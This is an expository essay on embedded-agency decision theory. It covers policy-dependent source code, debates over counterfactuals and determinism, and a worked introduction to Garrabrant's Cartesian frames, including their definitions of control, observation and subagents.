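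Philosophers have met the same choice in discussions of determinism. *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* describes two intuitions about a deterministic universe. One is that if you had chosen differently, no law of nature would have been violated, and the other is that the initial conditions would have been the same. Gallow argues that we can keep both, but the piece expresses doubt about his argument. Taylor's view is compatible with giving up either intuition, but it does not allow the robot's act to change while the whole past, the laws and its program stay the same. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* contains a formal parallel. When its embedded agent considers an action that has probability zero under its current policy, the agent infers that its observations must come from a universe other than the actual one.

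### Timeless and updateless choice

Counterfactual nonrealism leads most naturally to timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory. The agent first takes account of everything it has learned, which may include its own code, and then asks what each action would imply. Policy-dependent source code leads to updateless decision theory. Because the code depends on the whole policy, the agent has to compare whole policies, and it follows the one that would have seemed best before it observed anything.

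Demski and Garrabrant describe a card game in which this matters. Alice draws a high or a low card with equal probability and may show it to Bob. Bob, who is good at predicting how Alice thinks, then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she has a low card and shows it, p is 0 and she loses nothing. But if her policy is to show low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws a high card. That policy costs her 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, p is always 1/2 and she always loses 25 cents.

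Before the draw, Alice would choose never to show her card, but once she has seen a low card, showing it looks better. An agent that updates on its card will abandon the plan it would have committed to beforehand, while an updateless agent will keep to it. Taylor sees this consistency as another reason to prefer policy-dependent source code.

Her version is updateless about observations but keeps learning logical facts, including which programs produce which behaviour. Demski had pointed out that an agent without such knowledge could not be trusted to connect a policy with the right code, since making those connections takes reasoning.

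### Which other program?

Taylor admits that her view does not determine which program B is. Many programs take Y, and they might have come from different programmers with different aims. She says this makes no difference in most decision problems, but that the theory is incomplete where it does. A commenter proposed that B be a program exactly like A except that it returns Y in this one situation. Taylor accepted this as one version of her view, but warned that inserting a special case can be a foolish way to change a program and could lead to a bad outcome in a problem such as Troll Bridge.

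Demski's main objection is that the choice of B can change the rewards. Suppose an agent repeatedly faces the five-and-ten problem, getting 10 for going left and 5 for going right, and has learned to go left. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine a version of itself that had the same experiences and still goes right. The most likely world containing such an agent may be very different from the real one. If going right usually yields 100 in that kind of world, the agent will go right, even though it would get 5 in the real world.

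Demski makes this more precise with a series of "exceptional selves". The Nth self goes left for its first N turns. After that, it goes right whenever right turns make up no more than 1/N of its turns so far, and left otherwise. If the worlds that produce such agents vary widely, and one in ten is much better than anything achievable in the real world, then one of the first ten or so exceptional selves probably lives in one of those better worlds. Whenever the real agent's share of right turns falls to a tenth, that lucky self would go right in its place. The real agent copies it, since doing anything else would show that it was not the lucky one. It would go right about one turn in ten for ever and average 9.5 instead of 10. He admits that he is guessing how such an agent would reason, because Taylor has not given a full decision procedure.

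Taylor replies that we should distinguish the utility function an agent thinks it has from the one its behaviour reveals. Suppose an agent thinks it is maximising a function U, which favours going left. To imagine going right, it has to suppose that going right maximises U, that it is really maximising something else, or that it does not maximise anything. A logical counterfactual requires the first supposition, since it keeps the program fixed. Taylor thinks this is the strangest of the three, because it is much easier to imagine an agent with other aims than to imagine that going right is the best way to get what going left provides.

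Taylor also notes a resemblance to the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An evidential decision theorist may refuse to smoke because smoking is a sign of the lesion. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) evaluates the choice by an external intervention on smoking, which leaves the lesion unchanged. Taylor expects her view to have much in common with evidential decision theory, since both treat what sort of agent one is as a consequence of one's policy. She thought she needed to revisit the lesion problem before she could say more.

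Demski found the view more plausible after this exchange but still expected his objection to defeat it, and he seems to be right that Taylor has not answered it. She shows that the world in which going right maximises U is stranger than the alternatives. He objected that rewards in the alternatives may be irrelevant to the agent's actual choice. A logical counterfactual, though incoherent, is at least meant to keep the payoffs the same. Taylor could stipulate that the payoffs stay the same while the program changes, and the lucky world would then no longer be attractive. But that would be an intervention on the program, and she would need a rule for which facts it holds fixed. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the contents of the closed box have to change with the program.

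### Choice in a deterministic world

Chris Leong, who has written a series of posts on counterfactuals, thinks there may be no neat rule to find. We ordinarily suppose that we could really take any of several actions, and that the best choice is the best of these. If we come to believe that the universe is deterministic, nothing in our new picture matches that idea exactly. Leong argues that counterfactuals are our attempt to find the closest substitute, and that we should expect it to be imperfect. He adds that quantum mechanics does not restore the everyday idea, because it replaces fixed events with fixed probabilities, which don't give us control either.

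Newcomb's problem shows how the substitutes conflict. To compare taking one box with taking two, it seems fair to keep the past the same, including the money in the closed box. But the problem stipulates a reliable predictor, so the contents should match the choice. Causal decision theory keeps the past fixed and allows an act the predictor did not foresee, while an updateless theory keeps the predictor reliable and compares agents whose closed boxes have different contents. Leong once thought the problem's conditions settled the matter in favour of taking one box, but he later decided he still had to explain why those conditions matter more than a fair comparison.

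Policy-dependent source code has the same tradeoff. It preserves the link between a program and its output, but requires comparing robots with different histories. Demski's lucky self is an extreme case of the unfair comparison that worries Leong.

### Can we explain counterfactuals without using them?

Leong also claims that we can understand counterfactuals only from within counterfactual reasoning. He asks why agents should not use absurd counterfactuals, such as "if I publish this post, the world will explode". The natural answer is that agents who reason that way would do badly, but to say so we have to imagine them in possible situations that somebody has to choose. An agent that recognises a certain set of worlds as possible will usually find that the best decision theory is one built on that same set.

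Leong gives his reasons in *$1000 USD prize*, a 2022 post offering that sum for the best essay on the idea. He rejects David Lewis's view that other possible worlds are as real as ours, and concludes that counterfactuals are at least partly a human construction. If they are built into the way we think, we can examine them only by using them. If they are a tool we adopted, we justify it by imagining how we would do with different tools in different circumstances, which uses counterfactuals twice.

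The winning entry, *Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"* (tailcalled, 2022), argues that causation is real even though counterfactuals are invented. Evolution produces many slightly different organisms in a causal world, and those that reason causally leave more descendants. This account describes what happened without assuming any counterfactuals. The entry also sketches a proof that someone choosing a program to release into the world should prefer one that follows causal decision theory. The proof assumes unlimited computing power, preferences about consequences, and a program that affects the world only through its outputs. The result no longer holds if others can read the program and predict what it will do.

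The evolutionary story is a good reply to the charge that we can't say anything about counterfactuals without presupposing them, but it doesn't settle which counterfactuals to use in Newcomb's problem. tailcalled also concedes that some of the circularity may return when we say that organisms survived because they reasoned causally. A commenter added that judging one decision theory better than another already requires a decision theory.

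Others thought the circularity Leong had found was not special to counterfactuals. We cannot justify our standards of reasoning without reasoning either, so it may be one instance of a very general problem. Leong replied that counterfactuals are harder to do without than most concepts, and that the concept of a chair does not seem circular in the same way. This is true, but logic and probability are just as hard to do without, and he allowed that probability might be circular too.

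Leong records what may be the best objection to his view, that needing counterfactuals to justify their use is different from needing them to understand what they mean. He answers that without them we could manipulate symbols but would not understand what we were doing, since even a rule of the form "given this string, do that" has a counterfactual element. Taylor and Demski disagreed about a similar case. Demski held that treating an agent as a function of its observations already means accepting facts about what it would do if it observed something else. Taylor answered that a program's output on a given input is a fact of logic, whether or not the input ever occurs. She seems right. A list of inputs and outputs can have a clear meaning without counterfactuals, although we need more than the list to say what the world would have been like if another input had arrived.

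The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions theories that analyse counterfactuals in terms of laws of nature or explanation, and others that analyse laws in terms of counterfactuals. All of them are controversial, but if one that analyses counterfactuals succeeds, Leong's claim is false. A commenter on *$1000 USD prize* offered a more practical answer, that the brain builds a model of the world and we use that model to reason about counterfactuals. On this view, which counterfactuals to use when choosing is a question for decision theory rather than for general reflection on counterfactuals.

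Leong later found an example of how circular reasoning could still make progress. *Getting Unstuck on Counterfactuals* discusses an argument by Stephen Casper in which an agent outside the universe uses causal decision theory to choose a program for an agent inside it, and picks one that follows functional decision theory. Trusting a theory that recommends its own replacement may seem odd, but Leong answers that we have to start from some theory and can use it to find a better one. This is reasonable, but the outside agent is in the same position as Alexei, since the world is already a function of the program it chooses.

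### What remains of the robot's puzzle

An agent-first starting point removes the contradiction. A robot that begins with "I am program A" has only one policy left, so to compare two it must imagine A returning something else. If it instead begins with its observations and possible policies, it can treat its code as something it discovers, and compare policies without supposing that any program returns the wrong answer.

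But the robot does not recover its original belief. It believed it could take Y given exactly the observations it had, whereas on Taylor's view a robot with the policy of taking Y would have observed something else. If the robot has already read "A" and worked out what A does, it must set aside what it has read to consider taking Y. The question "could A have returned Y?" has become "could the robot have been running another program?", and a determinist who knows the robot's history will answer no to both.

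Leong would avoid that answer by taking counterfactuals as basic instead of agency. He wants to be able to say "if I ran this experiment and got this result, the theory would be false" without adding that he could have run it. Taylor thought the two ways of speaking were nearly equivalent. They differ for the robot, because Leong's lets it compare X with Y even if Y was never open to it. His assumption seems preferable because it is weaker and still makes sense of deliberation, but the robot must still decide which imagined world goes with Y.

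Taylor puts the answer to that problem in the agent's model of the world, which predicts what the agent would observe if it followed each policy. Physics limits which models are acceptable, but she does not think it leaves only one. The agent can check the model's predictions only for the policy it follows, and Demski's agent goes wrong because of its model's predictions for the other policies.

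## Cartesian frames: choice, control and observation

Taylor's agent needs a model that gives a result for each policy it might follow. In October 2020 Scott Garrabrant, Demski's co-author on *Embedded Agency*, proposed the theory of Cartesian frames, which starts from a table of such results.

In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant objects that the usual models of agency take the agent and the environment as primitives with a simple, stable relation between inputs and outputs, and that they assume a single way of dividing the world into variables. His own tables contain no inputs, outputs or moments of time, so he has to derive these from the pattern of the entries.

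Garrabrant's (2020) slides for a talk on the theory, *Cartesian Frames*, list three influences: Marcus Hutter's model of agents, Pearl's work on causality, and game theory. Game theory best illustrates his aim. We can draw a game as a tree, which shows who moves when and what each player knows by then, or as a table, which shows only the result of each pair of complete strategies. Garrabrant wants to derive the tree from the table.

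Take the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of 12, and both get nothing if the other player rejects the proposal. Suppose the proposer can offer only 6 or 3. The payoffs, with the proposer's first, are:

| | Offer 6 | Offer 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Accept either** | 6, 6 | 9, 3 |
| **Accept only 6** | 6, 6 | 0, 0 |
| **Accept only 3** | 0, 0 | 9, 3 |
| **Reject either** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

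We can infer from the table that the responder hears the offer before she answers, because her rows include every combination of an answer to 6 and an answer to 3. If she had to answer before hearing the offer, she would have only the first and last rows.

### Frames as tables of possible worlds

Let W be a set of possible worlds. A Cartesian frame over W is a triple

C = (A, E, ·),

where A and E are sets and · is a function from A × E to W. The members of A are the ways the agent can be, and the members of E are the ways the environment can be. If the agent is a and the environment is e, the resulting world is a · e. When both sets are finite, we can write the frame as a matrix:

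| | e₁ | e₂ | e₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a₁** | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ |
| **a₂** | w₄ | w₅ | w₆ |
| **a₃** | w₇ | w₈ | w₉ |

Here a₃ · e₁ = w₇. In general, a world in W can appear in several cells or in none. Mathematicians already knew Cartesian frames as Chu spaces. Garrabrant renamed them because he interprets them in terms of agency, which raises different mathematical questions.

A frame resembles Savage's decision table, but it has no probabilities or utilities, and the agent does not rank the rows. Garrabrant avoids calling the rows actions, since a row may be a whole policy or any other way the agent can choose to be. But *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild 2021), a paper for philosophers, calls them acts and compares them to Jeffrey's propositions that an agent can make true if she pleases. Each column specifies how the world depends on what the agent does, so it has the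 same role as a hypothesis K in Joyce's formula for causal decision theory.

### What an agent can force

In a model with fixed outputs, someone has to decide exactly what counts as an output. When a person speaks, for example, it could be the movement of her mouth or the words she says. Garrabrant avoids the question by asking which facts about the world the agent can make true or false. He represents a property of the world by the set S of worlds that have it, and defines three terms:

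- S is ensurable if there is an a in A such that a · e is in S for every e in E. In the matrix, some row lies entirely inside S.
- S is preventable if there is an a in A such that a · e is outside S for every e in E. In the matrix, some row lies entirely outside S.
- S is controllable if it is both ensurable and preventable.

Garrabrant's main example is an agent who may or may not carry an umbrella. In the first version she has to decide without knowing the weather. We can write ur for the world in which she has an umbrella and it rains, ns for the one in which she has no umbrella and it is sunny, and so on:

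| C₁ | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| **Umbrella** | ur | us |
| **No umbrella** | nr | ns |

The first row lies inside {ur, us}, so she can ensure that she has an umbrella. The second row lies outside that set, so she can also prevent it. She therefore controls {ur, us}, and likewise {nr, ns}. She can ensure seven of the sixteen subsets of W, those that contain a whole row. The other five are larger sets, such as "she has an umbrella or it is sunny", and she cannot prevent any of them. She can neither ensure nor prevent "it rains", {ur, nr}, because each row contains one rainy world and one sunny world.

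Giving an agent more options, or removing some of the possible environments, never reduces what she controls. Control also doesn't depend on what she knows. If a row lies inside S, choosing it makes S true in every possible environment, even if she has no idea which one she is in.

### What an agent can respond to

Garrabrant also derives his version of an input from the agent's options. An agent can observe S if, for any two of her options, she has an option that amounts to "the first if S is true, and the second if not".

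To state this exactly, let a₀ and a₁ be two rows. The set if(S, a₀, a₁) contains every row a that meets two conditions for every e in E:

- if a · e is in S, then a · e = a₀ · e;
- if a · e is not in S, then a · e = a₁ · e.

S is observable if if(S, a₀, a₁) has at least one member for every choice of a₀ and a₁.

The agent in C₁ can't observe the rain. To do so she would need the option "umbrella if it rains, no umbrella if not", whose row would be ur, ns, but C₁ has no such row. The only properties she can observe are the empty set, which is never true, and W, which is always true.

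Now suppose she finds out about the weather before choosing. She gains two options:

| C₂ | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| **Umbrella** | ur | us |
| **No umbrella** | nr | ns |
| **Umbrella only if it rains** | ur | ns |
| **Umbrella only if it is sunny** | nr | us |

The rows contain every combination of a result for rain and a result for sun, so for any two rows, some row matches the first when it rains and the second when it is sunny. She can therefore observe {ur, nr} and {us, ns}, as well as the empty set and W.

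She still controls {ur, us} and {nr, ns}, and she now controls {ur, ns} and {nr, us} too. She controls {ur, ns}, the property that her umbrella matches the weather, because the third row guarantees it and the fourth rules it out.

The matrix doesn't determine which of her options are basic. We might naturally treat carrying an umbrella and not carrying one as basic, and the last two rows as policies built from them. Garrabrant points out that we could equally start with "match the weather" and "do the opposite". Carrying an umbrella whatever happens would then be a conditional policy, which matches the weather when it rains and does the opposite when it is sunny.

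### The meteor

In the third version, a meteor may hit the Earth before the agent is born. The new world m contains neither her nor any question about her umbrella:

| C₃ | Rain | Sun | Meteor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Umbrella** | ur | us | m |
| **No umbrella** | nr | ns | m |
| **Umbrella only if it rains** | ur | ns | m |
| **Umbrella only if it is sunny** | nr | us | m |

She now controls nothing. Every row contains m, so she can ensure only sets that include m and prevent only sets that exclude it. She can still ensure {ur, us, m}, meaning that she has an umbrella unless the meteor strikes.

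Garrabrant suggests two ways to avoid concluding that the agent has no outputs. We could count everything she can ensure as an output, or we could assume there is no meteor. Garrabrant and colleagues define assuming as deleting columns. Without the meteor column, the agent again controls whether she has an umbrella.

Some such assumption is necessary in almost any realistic case, because a single column, however improbable, can remove control. Kenton and colleagues illustrate agency with a mouse that slips on the ice a quarter of the time. If the worlds record only where the mouse ends up, it doesn't control its position, and it still wouldn't if it slipped once in a million attempts. Garrabrant and colleagues say that adding probabilities for the environments would be useful, but their definitions don't include any.

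The observable properties of C₃ are strange too. They are the eight unions of the sets {ur, nr}, {us, ns} and {m}, including the empty set and W. So the agent can "observe" whether the meteor strikes, although she does not exist if it does. This is because all her options have the same result in the meteor column, so any of them can serve as the meteor part of a conditional policy.

### Why an agent cannot observe what it controls

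In all three frames, no property is both controllable and observable. Garrabrant uses a lemma about columns to prove that this is true of every frame with at least one possible environment.

**Lemma.** If S is observable, every column lies entirely inside S or entirely outside it.

Suppose S is observable but some column e contains worlds both inside and outside S. Then there are rows a₀ and a₁ such that a₀ · e is outside S and a₁ · e is inside S. Because S is observable, there is a row a in if(S, a₀, a₁). If a · e is in S, it must equal a₀ · e, which is outside S. If a · e is outside S, it must equal a₁ · e, which is inside S. Both cases are contradictory, so no such column exists.

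**Theorem.** If E is not empty, no S is both controllable and observable.

Suppose S is controllable. Then one row lies entirely inside S and another entirely outside it. Since E is not empty, we can pick a column, and it contains a world from each of these rows. That column is therefore neither entirely inside S nor entirely outside it, so by the lemma S is not observable.

The condition on E is necessary. If there are no columns, the rows have no entries, so each row lies trivially both inside and outside every S. An agent with at least one option would then control and observe every S.

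The lemma gives a necessary condition for observing S, but not a sufficient one. In C₁ the rain column lies inside "it rains" and the sun column lies outside it, yet the agent cannot observe the rain because she lacks the conditional options. The lemma also implies that if an agent can both observe and ensure S, then S is true in every cell. If she can ensure S, some row lies inside S, so every column contains a world in S and, by the lemma, lies entirely in S.

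Garrabrant gives a second proof in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, which divides an agent that can observe S into two. In the umbrella example, one agent chooses what to do if it rains, and the other chooses what to do if it is sunny:

| | Rain |
|---|---|
| **Umbrella** | ur |
| **No umbrella** | nr |

| | Sun |
|---|---|
| **Umbrella** | us |
| **No umbrella** | ns |

The environment determines which of these two games they play, so the combined agent has to choose an option for each. This gives four pairs, which are the four rows of C₂. To ensure rain, the combined agent would have to ensure it even in the second game, where every world is sunny, which is possible only if that game has no columns. Likewise, it could prevent rain only if the first game had no columns. An agent that controlled the rain could do both, so it would have no possible environments.

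Price argued similarly that a deliberating agent cannot think both that she knows something is so and that she can decide whether it is. Garrabrant's theorem doesn't mention knowledge or assume a direction of time. Another difference is that Price's deliberator puts each matter into one of two groups, while a frame can include properties that the agent neither observes nor controls, such as the rain in C₁.

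The theorem also explains why a fast computer could not always truthfully tell Taylor's agent what it was about to do. The computer could find a true message for every policy except "do the opposite". An agent that could both control and observe S would have such a policy, because observing S requires the agent to have every conditional option, including "make S false if it is true, and true if it is false". The theorem depends on the definition requiring every option. An agent that lacks the contrary option may receive an accurate prediction of its own behaviour and act on it, but Garrabrant would not say that it observes what it is going to do.

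### The bystander and the all-powerful agent

Two more frames show how far these definitions are from the ordinary meanings of the words. The first describes a bystander who has no choices:

| C₄ | e₁ | e₂ | e₃ | e₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Only option** | ur | nr | us | ns |

She controls nothing, because her only option can't both ensure and prevent the same subset of W. But she can observe all sixteen subsets, because for any subset S, taking her only option if S holds and her only option if it doesn't is the same as just taking that option.

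In the second frame, the agent chooses both the umbrella and the weather:

| C₅ | Only environment |
|---|---|
| **a₁** | ur |
| **a₂** | nr |
| **a₃** | us |
| **a₄** | ns |

This agent can bring about any world in W. It controls fourteen of the sixteen subsets of W, and the only two it can't control, the empty set and W itself, are the only two it can observe.

Garrabrant agrees that this is counterintuitive, since we would expect an all-powerful agent to see everything and might call the bystander blind. He answers that the framework is about choices, and that its closest thing to an input is the answer to the question "What can I condition my choices on?" Observing in this sense is a fact about which options an agent has, not something she does, like turning on a weather forecast. The bystander has every conditional option because she has only one option, while the all-powerful agent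 could always falsify whatever it tried to condition on.

The idea comes from Garrabrant's earlier post *Knowledge is Freedom*, which defines knowing something as having a set of available policies that is closed under conditionals on that thing. If an agent can follow policies f and g, and knows whether the sky is blue, it can also follow "f if the sky is blue, otherwise g".

His explanation makes the results consistent, but "observe" no longer has its ordinary meaning. Normally, someone who observes the rain receives information about it, but an agent in a frame can observe something without receiving any. Suppose a prisoner in a windowless cell can sit, stand or shout. If the worlds in W record only the weather, all three options lead to the same world in each column. Garrabrant and colleagues treat such options as a single act, so the prisoner is a bystander and observes the weather.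 If the worlds also record whether she is standing, her options differ and she no longer observes the weather, even though nothing in the cell has changed.

An agent can also receive information without observing anything in Garrabrant's sense. The robot that reads its own code is an example, if we describe it as Taylor does. The robot either always takes X or always takes Y, and there is one possible environment:

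| C₆ | Only environment |
|---|---|
| **Always take X** | w₀: runs A, reads "A", takes X |
| **Always take Y** | w₁: runs B, reads "B", takes Y |

The robot controls which program it runs, so by the theorem it cannot observe which program it runs, even though it reads the answer in both worlds. To observe it in Garrabrant's sense, the robot would need the option "take Y if I run A, and X if I run B". It has no such option, because a robot that runs A takes X. This fits Taylor's diagnosis of the robot's mistake.

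The definition is also demanding in that losing one conditional option can take away an observation. If we delete the last row of C₂, the agent can no longer observe the rain, even though she can still carry an umbrella only when it rains, which she could hardly do without some information about the weather. Adding options can take away observations too. If we give the bystander a second option that leads to different worlds, there will be things she can no longer observe.

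"Observable" is therefore best read as "available as a condition for any choice". This notion of input suits decision theory, where information matters because it lets an agent act differently. It is less suitable as a foundation for physics, because Taylor's agent tests laws by comparing predictions with what it sees. To do that, it must receive information, and the bystander in C₄ may never receive any.

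Engineers also use "controllable" and "observable" in control theory, but with different meanings. According to IEEE's *Observability*, a system is observable if its inputs and outputs over a finite time are enough to determine its internal state. A system can be both controllable and observable in the engineers' sense, so Garrabrant's theorem doesn't apply to those meanings.

### What a frame takes as basic

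Garrabrant lists three things that he takes as basic:

- an agent's ability to choose freely between options;
- a collection of ways in which those options can correspond to complete histories of the world;
- a notion of when two histories count as the same in some less detailed model.

From these he derives controllables, which replace outputs, and observables, which replace inputs. He also derives notions of time and of agents within agents. The theory doesn't include what the agent wants, should do or actually does, although someone could add these later.

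These things are basic only in the modelling sense, but Garrabrant doesn't explain choice in other terms. In *Knowledge is Freedom*, he defines an agent's policies as those it could implement, but admits that he is confused about the word "could". If the universe is deterministic, a complete physical description gives one history and doesn't specify which others belong in the remaining rows, so somebody has to supply them.

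A frame also doesn't determine which things are agents. If we swap the rows and columns of C₁, we get an equally good frame in which the weather chooses between rain and sun, and controls whether it rains. Kenton and colleagues would not count the weather as an agent, because it doesn't adapt to what its "actions" achieve. A frame has no comparable test, and describes the options of something we have already decided to treat as an agent.

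The second item on Garrabrant's list includes a lot, because it covers every counterfactual about the agent's choices. Garrabrant and colleagues use Newcomb's problem as an example of a decision matrix. With amounts of money in place of worlds, their frame is:

| | Money in the closed box | Closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
| **Take one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

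In this frame, the agent controls how many boxes she takes but not what is in the closed box. But suppose we trust the predictor completely and divide the same possibilities differently:

| | The predictor is right |
|---|---|
| **Take one box** | $1,000,000 |
| **Take both boxes** | $1,000 |

Now she controls the contents of the closed box as well. Both matrices satisfy the definition of a frame, and the theory has no rule for choosing between them. A causal decision theorist will use the first and a functional decision theorist the second. Frames let the two sides state their disagreement precisely, but anyone using them has to decide which counterfactuals are correct before writing down the matrix.

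### Frames without a fixed channel

In Hutter's AIXI, a fixed channel connects the agent and the environment. As Demski and Garrabrant describe it, at each step the agent sends out an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward. Each action is a function of all the earlier actions, observations and rewards, and each observation and reward is a function of that same history plus the latest action. The steps, the channel and the difference between an action and an observation are assumptions of the model.

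We can turn any such model into a frame. Each row is a complete policy, each column is a complete rule for how the environment responds, and each cell contains the whole history that the two produce. C₂ is a very short example, in which the agent receives one observation, rain or sun, and then takes one action. The matrix doesn't record which came first, so we can tell that the agent responds to the weather only because the weather is observable and the umbrella is not.

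Frames can also describe situations that AIXI can't. The meteor frame includes a world in which the agent never exists, whereas AIXI sends and receives a signal at every step in every environment. This matters for an embedded agent such as Emmy, since something in her environment could destroy her or prevent her from existing. A frame also doesn't require an exact boundary at which signals leave the agent. If Emmy can ensure that she says certain words, she can also ensure everything that follows logically from her saying them, so a frame doesn't have to specify which of these facts is her output.

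But a frame keeps the central assumption of dualism. If we fix a column, each option has one result, as in Alexei's video game. Demski and Garrabrant had denied that Emmy has such a function from options to results. Garrabrant accepts the assumption as a useful approximation with known limits. We can use different frames for the same worlds, such as one for a football team and one for each player.

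## Cartesian frames: levels of description, subagents and time

To use several frames for the same events, we need to know how the frames relate. Much of Garrabrant's theory describes how an agent's options change when we record the world in less detail, when we consider one member of a team instead of the whole team, and when time passes.

### Detailed and coarse worlds

Let W be a set of detailed worlds, V a set of coarse worlds, and p a function that sends each detailed world to its coarse description. If W records what Amy had for lunch and the colour of her socks, V might record only the lunch. To turn a frame over W into a frame over V, we apply p to every cell of the matrix:

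a ⋆ e = p(a · e).

The rows and columns stay as they were, and only the entries change.

Garrabrant's example, slightly simplified here, is an AI system that receives a number and has to answer whether it is prime. It can answer at once or work the answer out, which heats the machine. Each world records the kind of number, the answer and the temperature:

| | Number is prime | Number is not prime |
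|---|---|---|
| **Answer "yes" at once** | yes, cold | yes, cold |
| **Answer "no" at once** | no, cold | no, cold |
| **Work it out, answer correctly** | yes, hot | no, hot |
| **Work it out, answer wrongly** | no, hot | yes, hot |

If p deletes the temperature, the system can observe whether the number is prime in the coarse frame, because the rows of that frame contain every combination of an answer for primes and an answer for other numbers. It can't observe this in the detailed frame, where it would need an option that matches the first row when the number is prime and the second row when it is not. That option would require the system to answer correctly and stay cold, but working out the answer produces heat, and the detailed worlds include the temperature.

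Whatever an agent observes in a detailed frame it also observes in the coarse one, provided the coarse worlds still record it, because two rows that match in every detail still match after we delete some of the details.

Let T be a set of coarse worlds, and let S be the set of detailed worlds that p sends into T. The agent controls S if and only if it controls T, because a row of the detailed frame lies entirely inside S exactly when the same row of the coarse frame lies entirely inside T, and likewise for rows entirely outside. In both frames, the system above controls whether it answers "yes". In the detailed frame it also controls the temperature, but no set of coarse worlds corresponds to that.

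Garrabrant concludes that what an agent can observe depends on the level of description. His definitions support the stronger conclusion that an embedded agent with a choice can observe its surroundings, in his sense, only in descriptions that leave out some facts about the agent. Suppose each world records which option the agent took, and a property S holds in some columns and fails in others. To observe S, the agent would need, for any two different options a₀ and a₁, an option "a₀ if S, a₁ if not". That option would have to leave the record of a₀ in some columns and the record of a₁ in others, which is impossible because a single option leaves the same record in every column. So at this level the agent can observe only properties that hold in every cell or in none. A complete physical description would presumably contain such a record, since an embedded agent's policy is stored somewhere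 in its body.

### Comparing the options in two frames

Garrabrant and colleagues introduce their method of comparison with a driver who can take a seaside road or a highway. She then discovers a country road. The numbers show how much she likes each result:

| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seaside road** | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| **Highway** | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Country road** | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Her original frame, C = (A, E, ·), has only the seaside and highway rows. Call the full frame D = (B, F, ⋆). A morphism from C to D is a pair of functions, g from A to B and h from F to E, such that

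a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f

for every a in A and f in F. The function g translates the driver's old options into new ones, while h translates the weather in the new frame back into the weather in the old one. Both routes have to lead to the same result. Here g sends each old road to itself and h sends each kind of weather to itself, so the seaside road in the sun is worth 7 on either calculation.

No morphism runs from D to C, because it would have to translate the country road into an old road with a result worth 6, and no old road has one. Rohin Shah, who summarised the theory in his *Alignment Newsletter*, describes a morphism as an interface through which one agent can act in place of another. A morphism from C to D suggests that C's agent is in some sense weaker than D's, though he warns that this needs caveats. For example, D's agent may have no extra options but face fewer possible environments.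 If we delete the rain column from C, there is a morphism from C to what remains.

Some differences between frames don't matter to the agent. If two country roads on the driver's map have the same results, the matrix has two identical rows, and the roads are one option for her purposes. Two frames are biextensionally equivalent if, after we delete all duplicate rows and columns, they differ at most in the names of their rows and columns. Garrabrant usually treats equivalent frames as one frame.

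Describing worlds in less detail often creates duplicates. Suppose we record only whether a result is worth at least 5, and call it good if it is. The highway and the country road now have the same row, cloud and sun have the same column, and the frame shrinks to this:

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| **Seaside road** | bad | good |
| **Any other road** | good | good |

This is a small world in Savage's sense. Garrabrant and colleagues hope their tools will help with his question of whether the best act in a small world is also best in a larger one. Here it need not be, because the small frame contains no reason to prefer the country road to the highway, although the country road is better in all weathers. The theory describes exactly how the large world is reduced to the small one, but someone still has to decide which details are safe to drop.

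### Teams, members and commitments

Suppose Alice and Bob each decide whether to press a button, and the worlds record only whether anyone has pressed it. In this example of Shah's, the pair has complete control when we treat it as one agent:

| Alice and Bob | Only environment |
|---|---|
| **Press** | pressed |
| **Don't press** | not pressed |

In Alice's own frame, Bob belongs to the environment:

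| Alice | Bob presses | Bob doesn't press |
|---|---|---|
| **Press** | pressed | pressed |
| **Don't press** | pressed | not pressed |

Both frames contain the same two worlds. The team controls whether the button gets pressed, while Alice can ensure a press but can't prevent one.

Garrabrant calls Alice a subagent of the team, because she is playing a game whose results are the team's options. To state this formally, let Z be a frame whose cells contain options of the team instead of worlds. Its rows are Alice's choices, b, and its columns are Bob's, f. If e is the state of the team's environment, Alice's frame is

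b ⋄ (f, e) = (b ⋆ f) · e.

Alice and Bob together determine the team's action, b ⋆ f, and that action and the team's environment together determine the world. In general, C is a subagent of D if some frame Z over D's options produces C in this way, up to biextensional equivalence. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a subagent of a subagent is also a subagent. A personal assistant can therefore be a subagent of a sales department and of the whole company, though not of the finance department.

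We cannot always recover the team's frame from its members' frames. Alice's frame shows that something in her environment may press the button, and Bob's frame shows the same about his. Neither frame rules out that a third person, Charlie, is the one pressing it. If the worlds recorded who had pressed the button, we could recover the team's frame from the two members' frames.

A commitment creates another kind of subagent. If the driver promises herself not to take the country road, she deletes that row and faces the same weather with fewer options. Her committed self is a subagent of the driver who had all three roads open. An assumption deletes columns instead, as it did with the meteor. If she assumes that it will not rain, the seaside road is worth 5 or 7 and is never worse than the highway, but she has no new roads. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every subagent relation combines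 the two kinds described here: the larger agent commits to some of its options, and the subagent is then one member of a team that chooses among them. (Either step may be trivial.)

We can also split a single person into parts. Suppose Alice can cook one of two recipes or eat at one of two restaurants, which gives her four options. If she commits to eating out, two remain. If we instead externalise the choice between cooking and eating out, that choice becomes part of her environment. The remaining agent has to be ready for either, so it chooses both a recipe and a restaurant, which again gives four options. Internalising is the opposite operation and gives the agent control of something, but the two don't always cancel out. Externalising the rain changes nothing, because Alice never controlled it, but internalising it afterwards produces an agent who controls whether it rains.

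The twin prisoner's dilemma contains both kinds of subagent. Together, the two prisoners can be treated as a team with four options, one for each pair of acts, and an environment that does nothing. A functional decision theorist treats the player as this team after it has committed to matching acts, which leaves one option where each prisoner gets 3 and one where each gets 1. A causal decision theorist treats the player as one member of the team and puts the twin in her environment. Their disagreement about what the agent is becomes a disagreement about which subagent of the team she is.

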